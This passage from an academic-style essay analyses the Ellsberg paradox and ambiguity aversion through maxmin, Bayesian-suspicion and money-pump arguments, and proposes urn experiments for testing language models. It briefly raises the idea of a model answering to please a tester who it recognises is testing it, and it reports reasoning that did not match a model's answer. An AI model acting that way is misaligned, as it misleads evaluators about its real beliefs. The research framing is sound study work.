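If the two possible urns instead hold 40 yellow and 20 black, or the reverse, and φ stays the same, yellow rises to 32.4 and "red or black" to 66.2. The agent still prefers the known odds, but only slightly, because the ambiguity has shrunk while its attitude to ambiguity has stayed the same. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation of ambiguity from the agent's attitude to it as a key feature of their model. The separation would be useful for studying language models, because one that always chooses the known urn might be treating the other urn's odds as highly ambiguous or might be strongly averse to ambiguity. As φ bends more sharply, the agent's choices approach those of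 maxmin.

The α-maxmin rule and the smooth model, like maxmin, keep Savage's complete ordering but drop the sure-thing principle. The α-maxmin rule satisfies the principle only in special cases, such as when C has a single member, and the smooth model satisfies it when φ is linear.

### Ellsberg's case that the choices are reasonable

A consistent rule can still be foolish, so its defenders also need a reason for following it. Ellsberg's reason is that an estimate is different from one's confidence in it. A person can gather all the available evidence, settle on a best guess, and then ask how reliable it is. Savage had noted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that his own theory could not represent the difference.

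Ellsberg gives the example of an American who knows nothing about cricket. This person could happily follow Savage's axioms when betting on the coin toss that decides which team bats first. But if they had to bet heavily on England winning the match, Ellsberg would not be surprised to see them violate the axioms, even if their best guess was also 50–50.

Ellsberg also considers the obvious objection from a follower of Savage, that the estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so giving them more counts them twice. The reply is that the estimate rests on very little evidence. When several estimates are about equally reasonable, the rule favours options that do tolerably well under all of them without giving up much under the best guess. Ellsberg calls this conservatism rather than pessimism, because the agent can follow the rule without expecting the worst.

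He added that the behaviour is predictable and does not involve circular preferences or choosing options that are worse whatever happens. He saw no obvious basis for saying that it leads to worse results in the long run, though proponents of the sure-loss arguments against ambiguity aversion dispute this. He was not entirely confident, and admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised questions for him about the rationale.

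The double-counting objection has little force in the urns, where caution doesn't lower the expected winnings of an agent that thinks the unknown colours equally likely. In other choices, it can. Ellsberg noticed that his rule favours familiar options, whose odds people think they know, over new ones, even when the best guess slightly favours the new one. A model that gave advice by this rule would also favour familiar options, which its users might not want.

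His defence also rests on the people who stood by their choices after he showed them the conflict, which he took as a sign that they were following a norm of their own. GPT-4 did not stand by its choices when the prompt stated the invariance principle. This is some evidence against GPT-4 having a settled norm, but weaker than it would be for a person, because language models are trained to follow instructions and the prompt told GPT-4 it could safely use the principle.

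### Levi's reading: no ranking to violate

All of the rules so far produce a complete ranking of the bets, but the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* (Levi, 1986) that expected-utility assessments may fail to put a person's options in any order. He based this on the theory of inquiry, arguing that an inquirer should suspend judgment on disputed points while a question is still open.

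Some of the probabilities the agent hasn't ruled out for the urn make red the better bet, and others make yellow better. On Levi's account, neither bet is then better, but they aren't equally good either, and the agent may take either one. The same goes for "red or black" and "yellow or black". Someone who takes red and then "yellow or black" has made two permissible choices without expressing a preference in either case. Helzner (2026) explains in *From Insurance to Urns* that these choices therefore challenge the axiom requiring a complete ordering, not the sure-thing principle.

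This reading permits too much. It allows the Ellsberg pattern, but also the reverse pattern and both of the mixed pairs. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* accepts that sets of probabilities can make the usual choices permissible, but points out that this doesn't explain why an agent would come to prefer one particular bet each time. This gap is serious for language models, because the four that Bini and colleagues tested took the known urn every time, and a rule that permits either urn doesn't predict that.

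An agent that can't rank some pairs of bets needs another rule for choosing between them, and the worst-case rule is a natural candidate. The agent could rank one bet above another only when it is better under every probability in C, and compare worst cases when it has to choose between unranked bets. Its considered preferences would be incomplete, but it would make the same choices as a maxmin agent. The urn experiments on models require a choice, so they can't distinguish this agent from one that prefers the known bet outright.

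### A good rule and a good act

In *Rule Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (2017) offers a different defence, which concedes that the choice may be a mistake. He distinguishes act-rational agents, which choose the best act in each situation, from rule-rational agents, which adopt a rule that is best overall for each kind of situation, though not necessarily in every case.

In a lecture, *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality* (Aumann, 2008), Aumann gives the example of an experiment by the entomologist Andreas Bertsch. Bertsch put nectar only in the blue flowers of an artificial field while a group of bees was young, and later moved it to the yellow ones. The bees kept visiting the blue flowers until they starved. Outside the laboratory, flowers that give nectar early in a bee's life go on giving it, so the rule "go where you found nectar when young" works well there, but it failed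 in this contrived experiment. Aumann similarly fastens his seat belt even to drive slowly around the block, because working out when he doesn't need it isn't worth the trouble.

Feltkamp and Halevy (2000), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, applied the idea to Ellsberg's urns. They suggested that people learn their caution in environments where the same unknown odds recur, then carry it over to a single draw. The journal version, Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), proves that an agent with ordinary probabilities and a dislike of risk will avoid ambiguity if it thinks the problem may be a bundle of several positively correlated ones.

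For example, suppose you draw from an urn twice, putting the ball back in between, and each red ball pays $100. With an urn known to be half red and half black, you have a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $200. If the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, it gives you a 50% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of $200. Both urns pay $100 on average, but the unknown one is riskier because its two draws succeed or fail together. If your utility is the square root of the money, your expected utility is 8.5 with the known urn and 7.1 with the unknown one. The figures are the same if black pays, so you should prefer the known urn for either colour. With only one draw, the two urns are equally good, and a preference for the known one is a habit left over from the repeated case.

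Training could plausibly give a language model a habit of caution about undisclosed odds. Its training covers an enormous number of texts and tasks, few of which resemble a sealed urn, and this caution may serve well across most of them. The decisions of a widely used model may even be linked in practice. If thousands of users ask it about the same untested investment, its advice will be right or wrong for all of them.

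Ellsberg thinks the cautious bet can be a reasonable choice in itself. Aumann's defence doesn't go that far, because he said that rule rationality describes how people behave and has no normative implications. In one of his examples, a student turns down 20 German marks out of 100 because the split is insulting. Aumann understands the rule behind the refusal but would advise the student to take the money. By the same reasoning, a model's caution could come from a good rule and still be a mistake whenever it reduces the payoff in a one-off choice.

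### What would count as evidence for a rule

Finding a rule that fits two choices is easy. The three models in the table fit the Ellsberg pattern equally well, and so does the cruder rule "take the bet whose odds are stated". Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't help identify which rule an AI system follows. Nehring (2016) argues that such a theorem serves to redescribe a class of behaviour in compact mathematical form, and that the psychology behind behaviour can't be formally inferred from the behaviour alone. The theorem also assumes preferences over every possible act, whereas an experiment on an AI system collects a limited number of answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends using results designed for finite data in such cases.

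A model's explanation of its choices is also weak evidence. GPT-4, for example, gave mismatched explanations for its two urn choices. An explanation is more credible if changing the worst case changes the model's choices in the way the explanation implies.

Researchers also cannot find such a rule by measuring how closely a model follows expected utility. Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose among thirty urn gambles and estimated how strongly their choices followed expected utility. Some gambles specified the number of balls of every colour, and others specified it for only one colour. The estimate assumes that each event has a single probability, so any difference in how a model treated the ambiguous gambles would be mixed into the overall figure. For this reason, Helzner says the study does not test for ambiguity aversion.

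A better test uses some of a model's choices to predict others. The two indifference points that Binmore and colleagues measured in people would work. Suppose a model is indifferent between red and yellow when red makes up 23% of the urn. Under α-maxmin with the full range of splits, α must then be about 0.7, so the model should be indifferent between "red or black" and "yellow or black" when red makes up 41% of the urn. If the second figure is instead 34%, this version of the rule is wrong, even though the model shows the Ellsberg pattern in the standard urn.

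The maxmin rule also predicts how choices change with partial information. If the experimenter says that at least 15 of the sixty unknown balls are yellow, the worst-case value of the yellow bet rises from 0 to 16.7. A maxmin agent that previously refused to trade a sure $10 for the yellow ticket should now accept, provided its utility is roughly proportional to money. A model that avoids any bet with unstated odds would still refuse.

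The simplest test is to make the known urn slightly worse. Ellsberg reported that many people still preferred it with 49 winning balls out of 100 instead of 50, and expected them to switch at some point as the odds got worse. A model that uses known odds only to break ties should switch at 49. One that follows α-maxmin with α = 0.7 should keep choosing the known urn until it has about 30 winning balls, and a strict maxmin agent that treats any mixture as possible should choose it as long as it has at least one.

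## The view that a Bayesian could make the same choices

A Bayesian agent is an SEU agent that also updates its probabilities as it learns more. The proof that such an agent can't show the Ellsberg pattern assumes that yellow has the same chance of being drawn whichever bets are on offer. Someone who distrusts the person offering the bets may reject that assumption. If an offer to bet on yellow suggests that the urn is short of yellow balls, and an offer to bet on "red or black" suggests that it is short of black ones, then taking the known odds both times can maximise expected utility.

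### A suspicion that produces the pattern

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability q that a hostile tester has filled the three-colour urn against whichever unknown-odds bet is on offer. If the tester isn't hostile, the agent considers yellow and black equally likely.

Against a bet on yellow, a hostile tester leaves out the yellow balls, so the bet can't win. Otherwise it wins a third of the time:

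P(yellow wins) = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 − q)/3.

Against a bet on "red or black", a hostile tester leaves out the black balls, so only red can win:

P("red or black" wins) = q × 1/3 + (1 − q) × 2/3 = 2/3 − q/3.

The mix of yellow and black doesn't affect the other two bets, so red still has a 1/3 chance of winning and "yellow or black" a 2/3 chance. For any q above zero, red is therefore more likely to win than yellow, and "yellow or black" is more likely to win than "red or black", with a difference of q/3 in both cases. If q is 10%, yellow wins 30% of the time and red wins 33.3%, while "red or black" wins 63.3% of the time and "yellow or black" wins 66.7%.

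The difference from the original problem is that the state of the urn now depends on the bet. In Savage's theory, the agent's choice has no effect on which state the world is in, and Ellsberg's argument uses three states, one for each colour. Grant, Kline and colleagues (2016), in *A theory of robust experiments for choice under uncertainty*, restore the independence by adding a fourth state. In this state the ball is not red, and the experimenter swaps yellow for black or black for yellow whenever that makes the bet lose. Giving the fourth state a probability of 2q/3 produces the same chances as before:

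| Bet | Red drawn | Yellow drawn, no swap | Black drawn, no swap | Tester ready to swap | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | (1 − q)/3 |
| Red or black | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 | (2 − q)/3 |
| Yellow or black | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

With the extra column, the second choice no longer adds the same prize to both sides of the first. Adding black to the yellow bet makes it immune to swapping, so it also gains $100 in the fourth state, where adding black to the red bet gains nothing. The sure-thing principle only covers additions that are the same on both sides, so this agent doesn't violate it.

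Ellsberg's rule gives the same chances as the table when the agent's confidence in its estimate, ρ, equals 1 − q. An observer therefore can't distinguish a suspicious Bayesian from someone who follows that rule by their choices among these four bets.

A Bayesian who thinks yellow and black equally likely starts out indifferent in both choices, so even the slightest suspicion makes them prefer the known odds in both. If a model always takes the bet it considers better, a one-in-a-million suspicion is enough for it to choose the known urn 100 times out of 100, as the four models tested by Bini and colleagues did.

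Grant and colleagues suggest making one of the bets slightly worse, so that a negligible doubt can't explain the pattern. If red pays $95 instead of $100, an agent whose utility is proportional to money needs a q above 5% to prefer it to yellow. In the two-urn version, preferring a known urn with 49 winning balls out of 100 requires a suspicion above 2%. Preferring one with only 30 requires a suspicion above 40%, which is implausible unless something in the situation suggests cheating.

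### Healthy scepticism

Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, offered this kind of account to defend expected utility. Kadane, a self-declared admirer of the theory, saw the Allais and Ellsberg examples as a threat to it because the choices that violate it seem reasonable. Kadane argued that expected utility depends on everything the chooser believes, including beliefs about whoever is making the offers, and that neither example is a paradox if the chooser assigns some probability to that person behaving strategically.

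GPT-4 showed the Ellsberg pattern but not the Allais one, so the suspicion would have to be narrower in its case. This combination is possible because a tester would have to lie about the stated odds to cheat on the Allais problem, but can leave every yellow ball out of Ellsberg's urn without saying anything false.

The other party doesn't need to cheat at all. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that apparent aversion to uncertainty in betting follows if the bettor gives some probability to the other side knowing more. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a ball from an urn is red, and you think red and black equally likely. There is a 20% chance that the person across the table has looked inside and seen that all the balls are one colour. Someone who has looked will sell you the ticket only if the balls are black, while someone who hasn't will trade either way.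 An offer to sell is then bad news, and the ticket is worth

(0.8 × $50 + 0.1 × $0) / 0.9 = $44.44.

By the same reasoning, an offer to buy the ticket from you raises its value to $55.56. You would refuse to buy or sell at $50, even though your probability for red was one half before the offer. The same is true of a ticket on black. An observer who inferred your probabilities from your buying prices would find that they add up to only 89%, as if you were ambiguity-averse. Morris notes that proponents of subjective expected utility have always accepted such a gap between buying and selling prices.

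Ellsberg had tried to exclude this explanation in his doctoral thesis. In a passage quoted in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2015), he asks the reader to imagine that the person offering the gambles knows no more about the urn than the reader does, so that the offers carry no information. Dominiak and Duersch knew of no experiment that fully met this condition. Kadane's scepticism therefore does not undermine Ellsberg's thought experiment, but it gives reason to doubt that real subjects are ever in the situation it describes.

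*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ambiguity aversion can be Bayesian if the state of the world is correlated in the right way with the options offered or the choice made, but that almost any behaviour can be Bayesian on those terms. The post's author makes the Ellsberg choices without inferring that there is an opponent, and would still make them with 31 red balls in the urn. Explaining choices by hidden beliefs therefore requires some evidence of those beliefs other than the choices themselves.

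### Changing who fills the urn

Researchers can test for suspicion by varying the motives of the person who fills the urn while keeping the description of its contents the same. Dominiak and Duersch did this with people, using a three-colour urn in which another participant decided the unknown part. This participant lost whatever the bettor won in the hostile version, and won the same amount as the bettor in the friendly version. About half of the bettors took the known odds in both choices when the filler was hostile, but fewer than a quarter did when the filler was friendly. When the experimenters filled the urn and said nothing about how, choices resembled those in the hostile version.

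Removing suspicion may not explain all of this difference. A friendly filler also gives the bettor a reason to favour one unknown colour, in the hope that both will choose the same one.

The experiment also shows that suspecting a rigged urn isn't enough to justify the Ellsberg pattern when both choices concern the same urn. A hostile filler can't harm both unknown bets, because every ball that isn't yellow is red or black. The chance that yellow wins and the chance that "red or black" wins always add up to 1, as do the chances of the two known bets. A bettor who expects payment for both choices and cares only about average winnings therefore loses nothing by taking the unknown odds twice. To justify the pattern, the bettor has to suspect that the tester can act separately in each choice, by swapping the ball or filling a new urn. A model that meets the two choices in separate conversations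 could reasonably suppose that they involve different urns.

In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen gave the people who filled the urn no stake in the result. Each participant sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, and the symbols a participant received determined the outcome of their own ambiguous bet. Participants could bet on either symbol or on either side of a fair coin, for a prize of €4. In 14 of 16 sessions, with 418 people in all, the ambiguous bets were more popular than the coin. That version relied on people's unrewarded statements of how much they valued each bet. Chen then ran a version in which the choice of bet determined the payment, and in one session of 30 people, 63% chose an ambiguous bet.

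Chen's explanation is that people normally do well to avoid deals in which the other side knows more, and they keep doing so in the laboratory. This resembles Aumann's defence of rules that work well overall, and it has the same limit. A habit of distrust can explain why someone avoids the unknown urn, but avoiding it maximises expected utility only if the person actually believes that this urn may be rigged. People can also remain cautious when there is no informed party. In an experiment by Oechssler and Roomets that Chen cites, balls bouncing down a slope of irregularly placed nails determined the contents of the urn. Most subjects were still ambiguity-averse, at about the same rate as when a person could have chosen the contents.

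### Letting the bettor name the colour

The main objection to the Bayesian account uses a slightly changed procedure, in which the bettor names the winning colour after someone has filled and sealed Ellsberg's unknown urn of red and black balls. If the bettor's probability for red is p, the probability for black is 1 − p, and at least one of these is one half or more. A Bayesian names the likelier colour and has at least an even chance of winning, so it never strictly prefers the urn known to be half red and half black.

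Suspicion of the filler doesn't help here. A bettor who thinks the filler expected "red", and so put in black balls, should name black. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that a bettor who can't guess what the filler expected can let a fair coin pick the colour and be sure of an even chance. The only suspicion that still matters is that someone will tamper with the urn or the draw after hearing the colour, and an experimenter can guard against that by drawing in the open.

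A Bayesian could still choose red if the bets were tied, but Chen rules out ties in the three-colour urn by adding a small bonus. A bet on red pays $100, while a bet on yellow or black pays $101. Red has a probability of 1/3, and yellow and black have a combined probability of 2/3, so at least one of them is at least as likely as red. Betting on that colour is strictly better, so no ordinary probabilities about the sealed urn can justify betting on red.

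People still avoid unknown odds when they can choose which colour to bet on. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) let subjects pick a colour for each of four urns and then asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet. He compared each price with a random offer, which gave subjects a reason to answer honestly. With a prize of $2, the average price was $1.06 for an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and $0.88 for the urn with an unknown mix. With a prize of $20, the averages were $8.37 and $6.66. For the $20 round, Halevy used real beads in pouches and let subjects check the contents of the known one so that they wouldn't suspect a trick.

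*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) goes further, using a gamble that no one can rig by choosing the contents. The player draws a ball from an urn, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the two colours match. With a half-red, half-black urn, the chance of winning is 50%. If a share p of the balls is red, it is

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below 50% and reaches 58% when p is 0.7. A suspicious Bayesian has no reason to avoid the unknown urn, since a lopsided mixture only improves the chance of winning. Yet 55% of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred the known urn, and the study's design suggests that misunderstanding was not the main reason. Maxmin expected utility can't easily explain this either, because the worst possible mixture for the unknown urn is exactly as good as the known one.

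### Two-stage lotteries

Halevy's other two urns test whether people who avoid ambiguity are mishandling ordinary probabilities. Each urn in the experiment held ten balls, and subjects priced their bets before learning the contents of the last two:

- The known urn held five red and five black balls.
- The unknown urn could hold any mixture.
- For the third urn, a ticket drawn from a bag numbered 0 to 10 set the number of red balls.
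- For the fourth, one of two equally likely tickets made all ten balls red or all ten black.

The last two are two-stage lotteries, in which one random draw sets the odds for another. A bettor can work out the overall chance by multiplying through the stages, which economists call reducing the lottery. For the third urn, red has an average chance of

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 10) / (11 × 10) = 55/110 = 1/2,

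and the fourth urn also gives exactly one half. A subject who reduces lotteries should therefore set the same price for both of these urns as for the known one.

Of the 142 subjects, 114 priced the unknown urn differently from the known one, and 113 of those also priced the three urns with known odds differently from one another. Of the 28 who priced the known and unknown urns the same, 22 also priced the three equally. Halevy concludes that failing to reduce lotteries underlies the Ellsberg pattern. People may treat the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery over its possible contents and dislike the extra stage.

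A Bayesian has to combine the probabilities from the two stages, because expected utility depends only on the overall chance of each prize. Paying less for the third urn than for the first therefore departs from expected utility just as the Ellsberg pattern does, even if the person has ordinary probabilities at both stages. Distrust changes the probabilities that the agent puts into the calculation, whereas a failure to reduce leaves them unchanged and combines them by some other rule.

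Later studies found a weaker link. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk*, most of the subjects who were neutral about ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral. The subjects who reduced lotteries but were not neutral all came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that the link is much stronger when the first-stage probabilities are subjective than when they are objective. Most of its subjects, who included students and policy makers, correctly reduced lotteries with objective probabilities when the calculation was simple enough.

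Poor arithmetic therefore probably doesn't fully explain people's choices, and it is a less natural explanation for a reasoning model that can write out the multiplication. Halevy's urns would be a useful check. If a model values the three urns with known odds equally but still pays less for the unknown one, its caution doesn't come from a general failure to reduce compound lotteries.

### Would a language model suspect the tester?

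A model could have learned this suspicion in training. In much of what people write, a stranger who offers a bet and hides part of the set-up is a swindler, and a puzzle with a missing number often has a catch. Testers also send models deliberately misleading questions. A model exposed to such cases might treat a missing detail as a warning without saying so in its answer.

However, the usual prompt describes an imaginary urn. Nobody fills it or draws a ball, and the tester gains nothing if the model loses. The model would have to reason about what a person in the story should expect, and the story generally gives no hint of an opponent.

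A model that recognises Ellsberg's problem may expect a test rather than a rigged urn, and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. Chen raises a similar worry that when two options differ only in how uncertain they are, human subjects may feel that the experimenter expects them to pick the less uncertain one. A model that chose for this reason might be maximising expected utility by seeking the tester's approval, but its choice would reveal nothing about its beliefs about the urn.

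The urn experiments on language models don't rule out suspicion as an explanation for the models' choices, because the experimenters always chose the winning colours, and a hostile tester could have filled the unknown urn to make any of those colours unlikely.

Letting the model name its colour would test this directly. The prompt should say that someone sealed the urn beforehand and nobody can touch it afterwards, and the unknown urn should pay slightly more, to rule out ties. A suspicious Bayesian would switch to the unknown urn. A maxmin agent that considers every mixture possible would stay with the known one, because whichever colour it names might be missing. The two-ball gamble, with the same small bonus on the unknown urn, would add a second check. Both agents should then choose the unknown urn, so a model that chose the known one would fit neither account.

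An experimenter could also fix red as the winning colour and vary who filled the unknown urn. A Bayesian should take the known urn if the filler profits when the model loses, and the unknown urn if the filler profits when the model wins, because it would then expect the unknown urn to be full of red balls. It should be indifferent if a fair coin decided the colour of each ball. A change of choice would show only that the model can take motives into account, since a cautious rule-follower would also revise which mixtures it considers possible. But if the model kept choosing the known urn even when the filler profited from the model winning, suspicion of the filler would not explain its choice.

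The model's written reasoning could be further evidence of suspicion if it mentioned a rigged urn before the choice and stopped doing so once the prompt ruled out tampering. A failure to mention rigging would be weaker evidence against suspicion, because Qwen3-8B's written reasoning did not always match its answer. A suspicious Bayesian should also state a probability below one half that the colour on offer will win, and that probability should fall as the tester's motives get worse.

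## The view that the choices are incoherent and costly

Ellsberg saw no obvious basis for saying that his subjects' choices would leave them worse off in the long run, but critics think the Ellsberg pattern is a mistake that a clever trader could exploit for profit. Arguments of this type traditionally use either a Dutch book or a money pump. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that is certain to leave it worse off.

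### Two premiums for nothing

Suppose both choices from the three-colour urn are real, and a single draw settles them. Of the two tickets the agent picked, the red one pays $100 if the ball is red and the "yellow or black" one pays $100 if it isn't, so the agent collects exactly $100 whatever the draw. But the two tickets it turned down, yellow and "red or black", would also pay exactly $100 together.

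If the agent strictly prefers known odds, it will pay something to get them. Suppose it pays $5 to swap yellow for red, and another $5 to swap "red or black" for "yellow or black". It ends up with $90 for certain. If it had refused both swaps, it would have had $100 for certain, because the ambiguity in the two original bets cancels out.

The same habit can make an agent turn down a sure profit. Suppose an agent is offered two tickets on Ellsberg's two-colour urn with unknown proportions, one paying $100 if red is drawn and the other paying $100 if black is drawn, for $45 each. A maxmin agent that considers the tickets one at a time buys neither, even though buying both would cost $90 and guarantee $100.

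The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would consider the two choices together. A yellow ticket does badly when most of the unknown balls are black, which is when "red or black" does well. Together, the two tickets are worth $100 under every split, so a maxmin agent that knows about both choices pays no premium. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* illustrates this with boots. Suppose a yellow ticket is two left boots, a black ticket is two right boots, and a red ticket is a matching pair. A shopper can reasonably pay less for two left boots than for a matching pair. But two left boots plus the "red or black" bundle (one left, three right) make three pairs, the same as red plus "yellow or black".

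This reply requires the agent to know in advance that the second choice is coming. Suppose it pays $5 for red and only then hears about the other two tickets. If it added "red or black" to its red ticket, it would get nothing if the ball is yellow, and the two tickets together would have a worst-case expected value of $66.70. Adding "yellow or black" guarantees $100 in total, so it pays the second $5 and ends up with $90. The first purchase is the one to regret, although it looked reasonable at the time.

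Ordinary risk aversion has the same weakness, though. Someone with no other money whose utility is the square root of their wealth would take $45 over a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. If they were then offered $45 or a ticket that pays $100 if the same toss lands tails, they would take the $45 again. They would finish with $90, but the two tickets together would have paid $100 whichever way the coin landed. Each choice satisfies Savage's postulates if the person didn't foresee the other. The package argument is therefore an objection to making decisions one at a time, and it applies to some Bayesians too.

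It may still matter for language models, which often do make decisions one at a time. A model that answers related questions in separate conversations can't account for the risks cancelling out. A firm that used it for many small decisions could give up expected gains in each one through caution, with no overall benefit.

### Swapping out and back

Ambiguity-averse agents face more difficulty when they receive new information. Suppose a maxmin agent holds the "red or black" ticket and considers every split of the sixty balls possible. Someone has drawn a ball but not yet revealed it. A trader offers to replace the agent's ticket with a "yellow or black" one for $5. The agent accepts, because in the worst case the new ticket is worth $66.70 and the old one $33.30.

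Then it hears whether the ball is black. If it is, the ticket wins and there is nothing left to trade. If it isn't, the agent has to revise its probabilities, and the standard method is to update every member of its set by Bayes' rule. Write y for the original probability of yellow, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Then

P(red | not black) = (1/3) / (1/3 + y),

P(yellow | not black) = y / (1/3 + y).

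The chance of red now ranges from 1/3, if y is 2/3, to 1, if y is 0. The chance of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3. The "yellow or black" ticket can win only on yellow, so its worst-case value has dropped to $0. The "red or black" ticket can win only on red and is worth at least $33.30, so the agent pays another $5 to get its original ticket back.

| Ball drawn | Result if it never trades | Result after trading | Difference |
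|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $90 | −$10 |
| Yellow | $0 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Black | $100 | $95 | −$5 |

This is a money pump, because trading has made the agent worse off in every state. A less cautious agent is harder to exploit but not immune. If the probability of yellow lies between 1/4 and 5/12, the agent would pay up to $8.33 for the first swap but only $1.59 for the second. It would therefore refuse to pay $5 to swap back, but would complete the whole cycle of trades at $1 each.

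A Bayesian never pays to switch bets and then pays again to switch back, because the news rules out black without changing the relative probabilities of red and yellow. A Bayesian who favoured yellow over red before the news still does afterwards.

Other methods of updating don't remove the problem. For example, the agent could keep only the probabilities that made the news most likely. Here that means assuming the urn has no black balls, which makes yellow twice as likely as red, so the agent keeps its "yellow or black" ticket instead of swapping back. But it now loses money on the other choice. Starting with a yellow ticket, the agent pays $5 to swap it for red, hears that the ball isn't black, decides that yellow is twice as likely, and pays another $5 to swap back to yellow.

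Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, explain why an agent that considers only what can still happen cannot avoid some reversal. Once black is ruled out, choosing between red and yellow is the same problem as choosing between "red or black" and "yellow or black". Such an agent must favour the same colour in both choices, but the Ellsberg pattern favours red in one and yellow in the other.

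### Would the agent be embarrassed?

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein made the best-known criticism of this kind in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which was published in 2009 under another title. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it doesn't regret it after seeing an analysis of it that contains no new facts. People who judge an event less likely than a special case of that event usually fail this test, because they recognise the error once someone explains it.

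Ellsberg tested his colleagues' choices by challenging them, and those who stood by their choices seemed to pass. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this test was too easy because it covered only single choices. They think people should also have to face what their preferences imply over time, and argue that anyone who did ought to find the Ellsberg choices "absurd and embarrassing". An agent that ignores the coming reversal in its preferences will lose money to the money pump. One that anticipates the reversal will turn down free information, and one that adjusts its beliefs to prevent the reversal will let sunk costs affect its decisions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't think an economist should accept any of these behaviors as rational.

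Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that only the first is irrational. One might want a theory to allow any attitude to ambiguity, to make choices depend only on what can still happen, and to have agents carry out their plans. No theory can fully do all three. SEU doesn't allow every attitude to ambiguity, but Siniscalchi sees no principle of rationality that requires everyone to give up the same thing. A popular compromise slightly restricts both the allowed attitudes to ambiguity and the situations in which agents must carry out their plans.

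### Planning ahead

Siniscalchi prefers to drop the requirement that the agent carry out its plans, but to have the agent foresee that it won't carry them out. In the swap sequence, the agent predicts that it would swap back if it heard that the ball wasn't black. If it paid for the first swap, it would therefore end up with its old ticket and less money or, if the ball was black, with one winning ticket in place of another. It refuses the swap, and the trader makes nothing.

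The agent would still prefer to pay $5 for "yellow or black" and keep that bet, a plan worth $61.70 to it in the worst case. It settles for $33.30 because it can't rely on itself to keep the bet. It would pay up to the difference, $28.40, to avoid hearing the news, even though the news is free and true. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this an aversion to information.

Siniscalchi says that the agent is really paying for commitment. If it could bind itself to keep the "yellow or black" ticket, it wouldn't mind hearing the news. Someone who takes a 50% chance of $10 over a certain $2 isn't necessarily fond of risk, because the gamble pays more on average. Likewise, an agent that refuses information may value the information but value commitment more.

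Siniscalchi also points out that the news in this example has no use, even for a Bayesian, and gives another example where it does. With the urn used here, the agent chooses between "red or black" and a plain yellow ticket, but may wait to hear whether the ball is black before deciding. An agent that could commit would plan to take "red or black" if the ball is black and yellow otherwise. This plan wins on yellow or black and is worth $66.70, compared with $33.30 for the better ticket without the news. An agent that can't commit will still choose "red or black" after hearing "not black", so it gets $33.30 with or without the news, and its inability to commit cancels the full value of the information.

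The two sides disagree about whether it makes sense here for people to want to limit their own future choices. A smoker who throws away a packet of cigarettes is guarding against a craving. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say a method of handling probabilities isn't like a craving, because people can change it if they dislike its results. Siniscalchi agrees that people can change it, but concludes that if they have thought it over and kept it, theorists should accept the preference as theirs. In Siniscalchi's view, calling it irrational would then only express a different taste.

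That is a fair answer for someone betting their own money, but it is less convincing for an AI system that advises other people, since they lose out when it avoids useful information. Planning ahead also protects the agent only from trades it can foresee. If the news and the offer to swap back both come as a surprise, it pays twice, just as the naive agent does.

### Sticking to the plan

An agent can avoid losses even from surprise offers if it keeps to its original choice. Hanany and Klibanoff found a way for a maxmin agent to do this and still show the Ellsberg pattern. When news arrives, the agent updates only the probability distributions under which its original choice was best and discards the others.

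After swapping to "yellow or black", the agent keeps only the splits in which yellow is at least as likely as red. When it then hears "not black", the probability of yellow ranges from 1/2 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1/2. Its ticket is worth at least $50 and the old one might be worth only $33.30, so it has no reason to swap back. If it had first chosen red over yellow instead, it would have kept the splits in which yellow is no more likely than red, and the same news would have left the probability of red between 1/2 and 1. Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extended the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion.

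With only two options, the agent can keep both its plans by treating red and yellow as equally likely after the news, whatever it chose before. This stops working when Hanany and Klibanoff add an option that pays about $52.80 if the ball isn't black. In their example, where the probability of yellow starts between 1/4 and 5/12, the new option doesn't change the agent's plan in either problem. But if the agent treated the two colors as equally likely after the news, it would prefer a certain $52.80 to a ticket worth $50, so it would abandon both plans. To keep them, it has to believe that red is more likely in one problem and yellow in the other, after hearing the same news about the same urn.

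Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and they give an example with a sunk cost. An agent can pay a fee to win $100 if the ball is black. If the ball isn't black, the agent gets a free $100 bet on red or yellow, whether or not it paid. At a fee of $30, its best plan is to pay and later bet on yellow, which wins if the ball is yellow or black and is worth $66.70 − $30 = $36.70. At $40, its best plan is to keep its money and bet on red, which is worth $33.30. If the ball turns out not to be black, the free bet is the same in both cases and any fee is already spent, but the agent bets on yellow if it paid and on red if it didn't.

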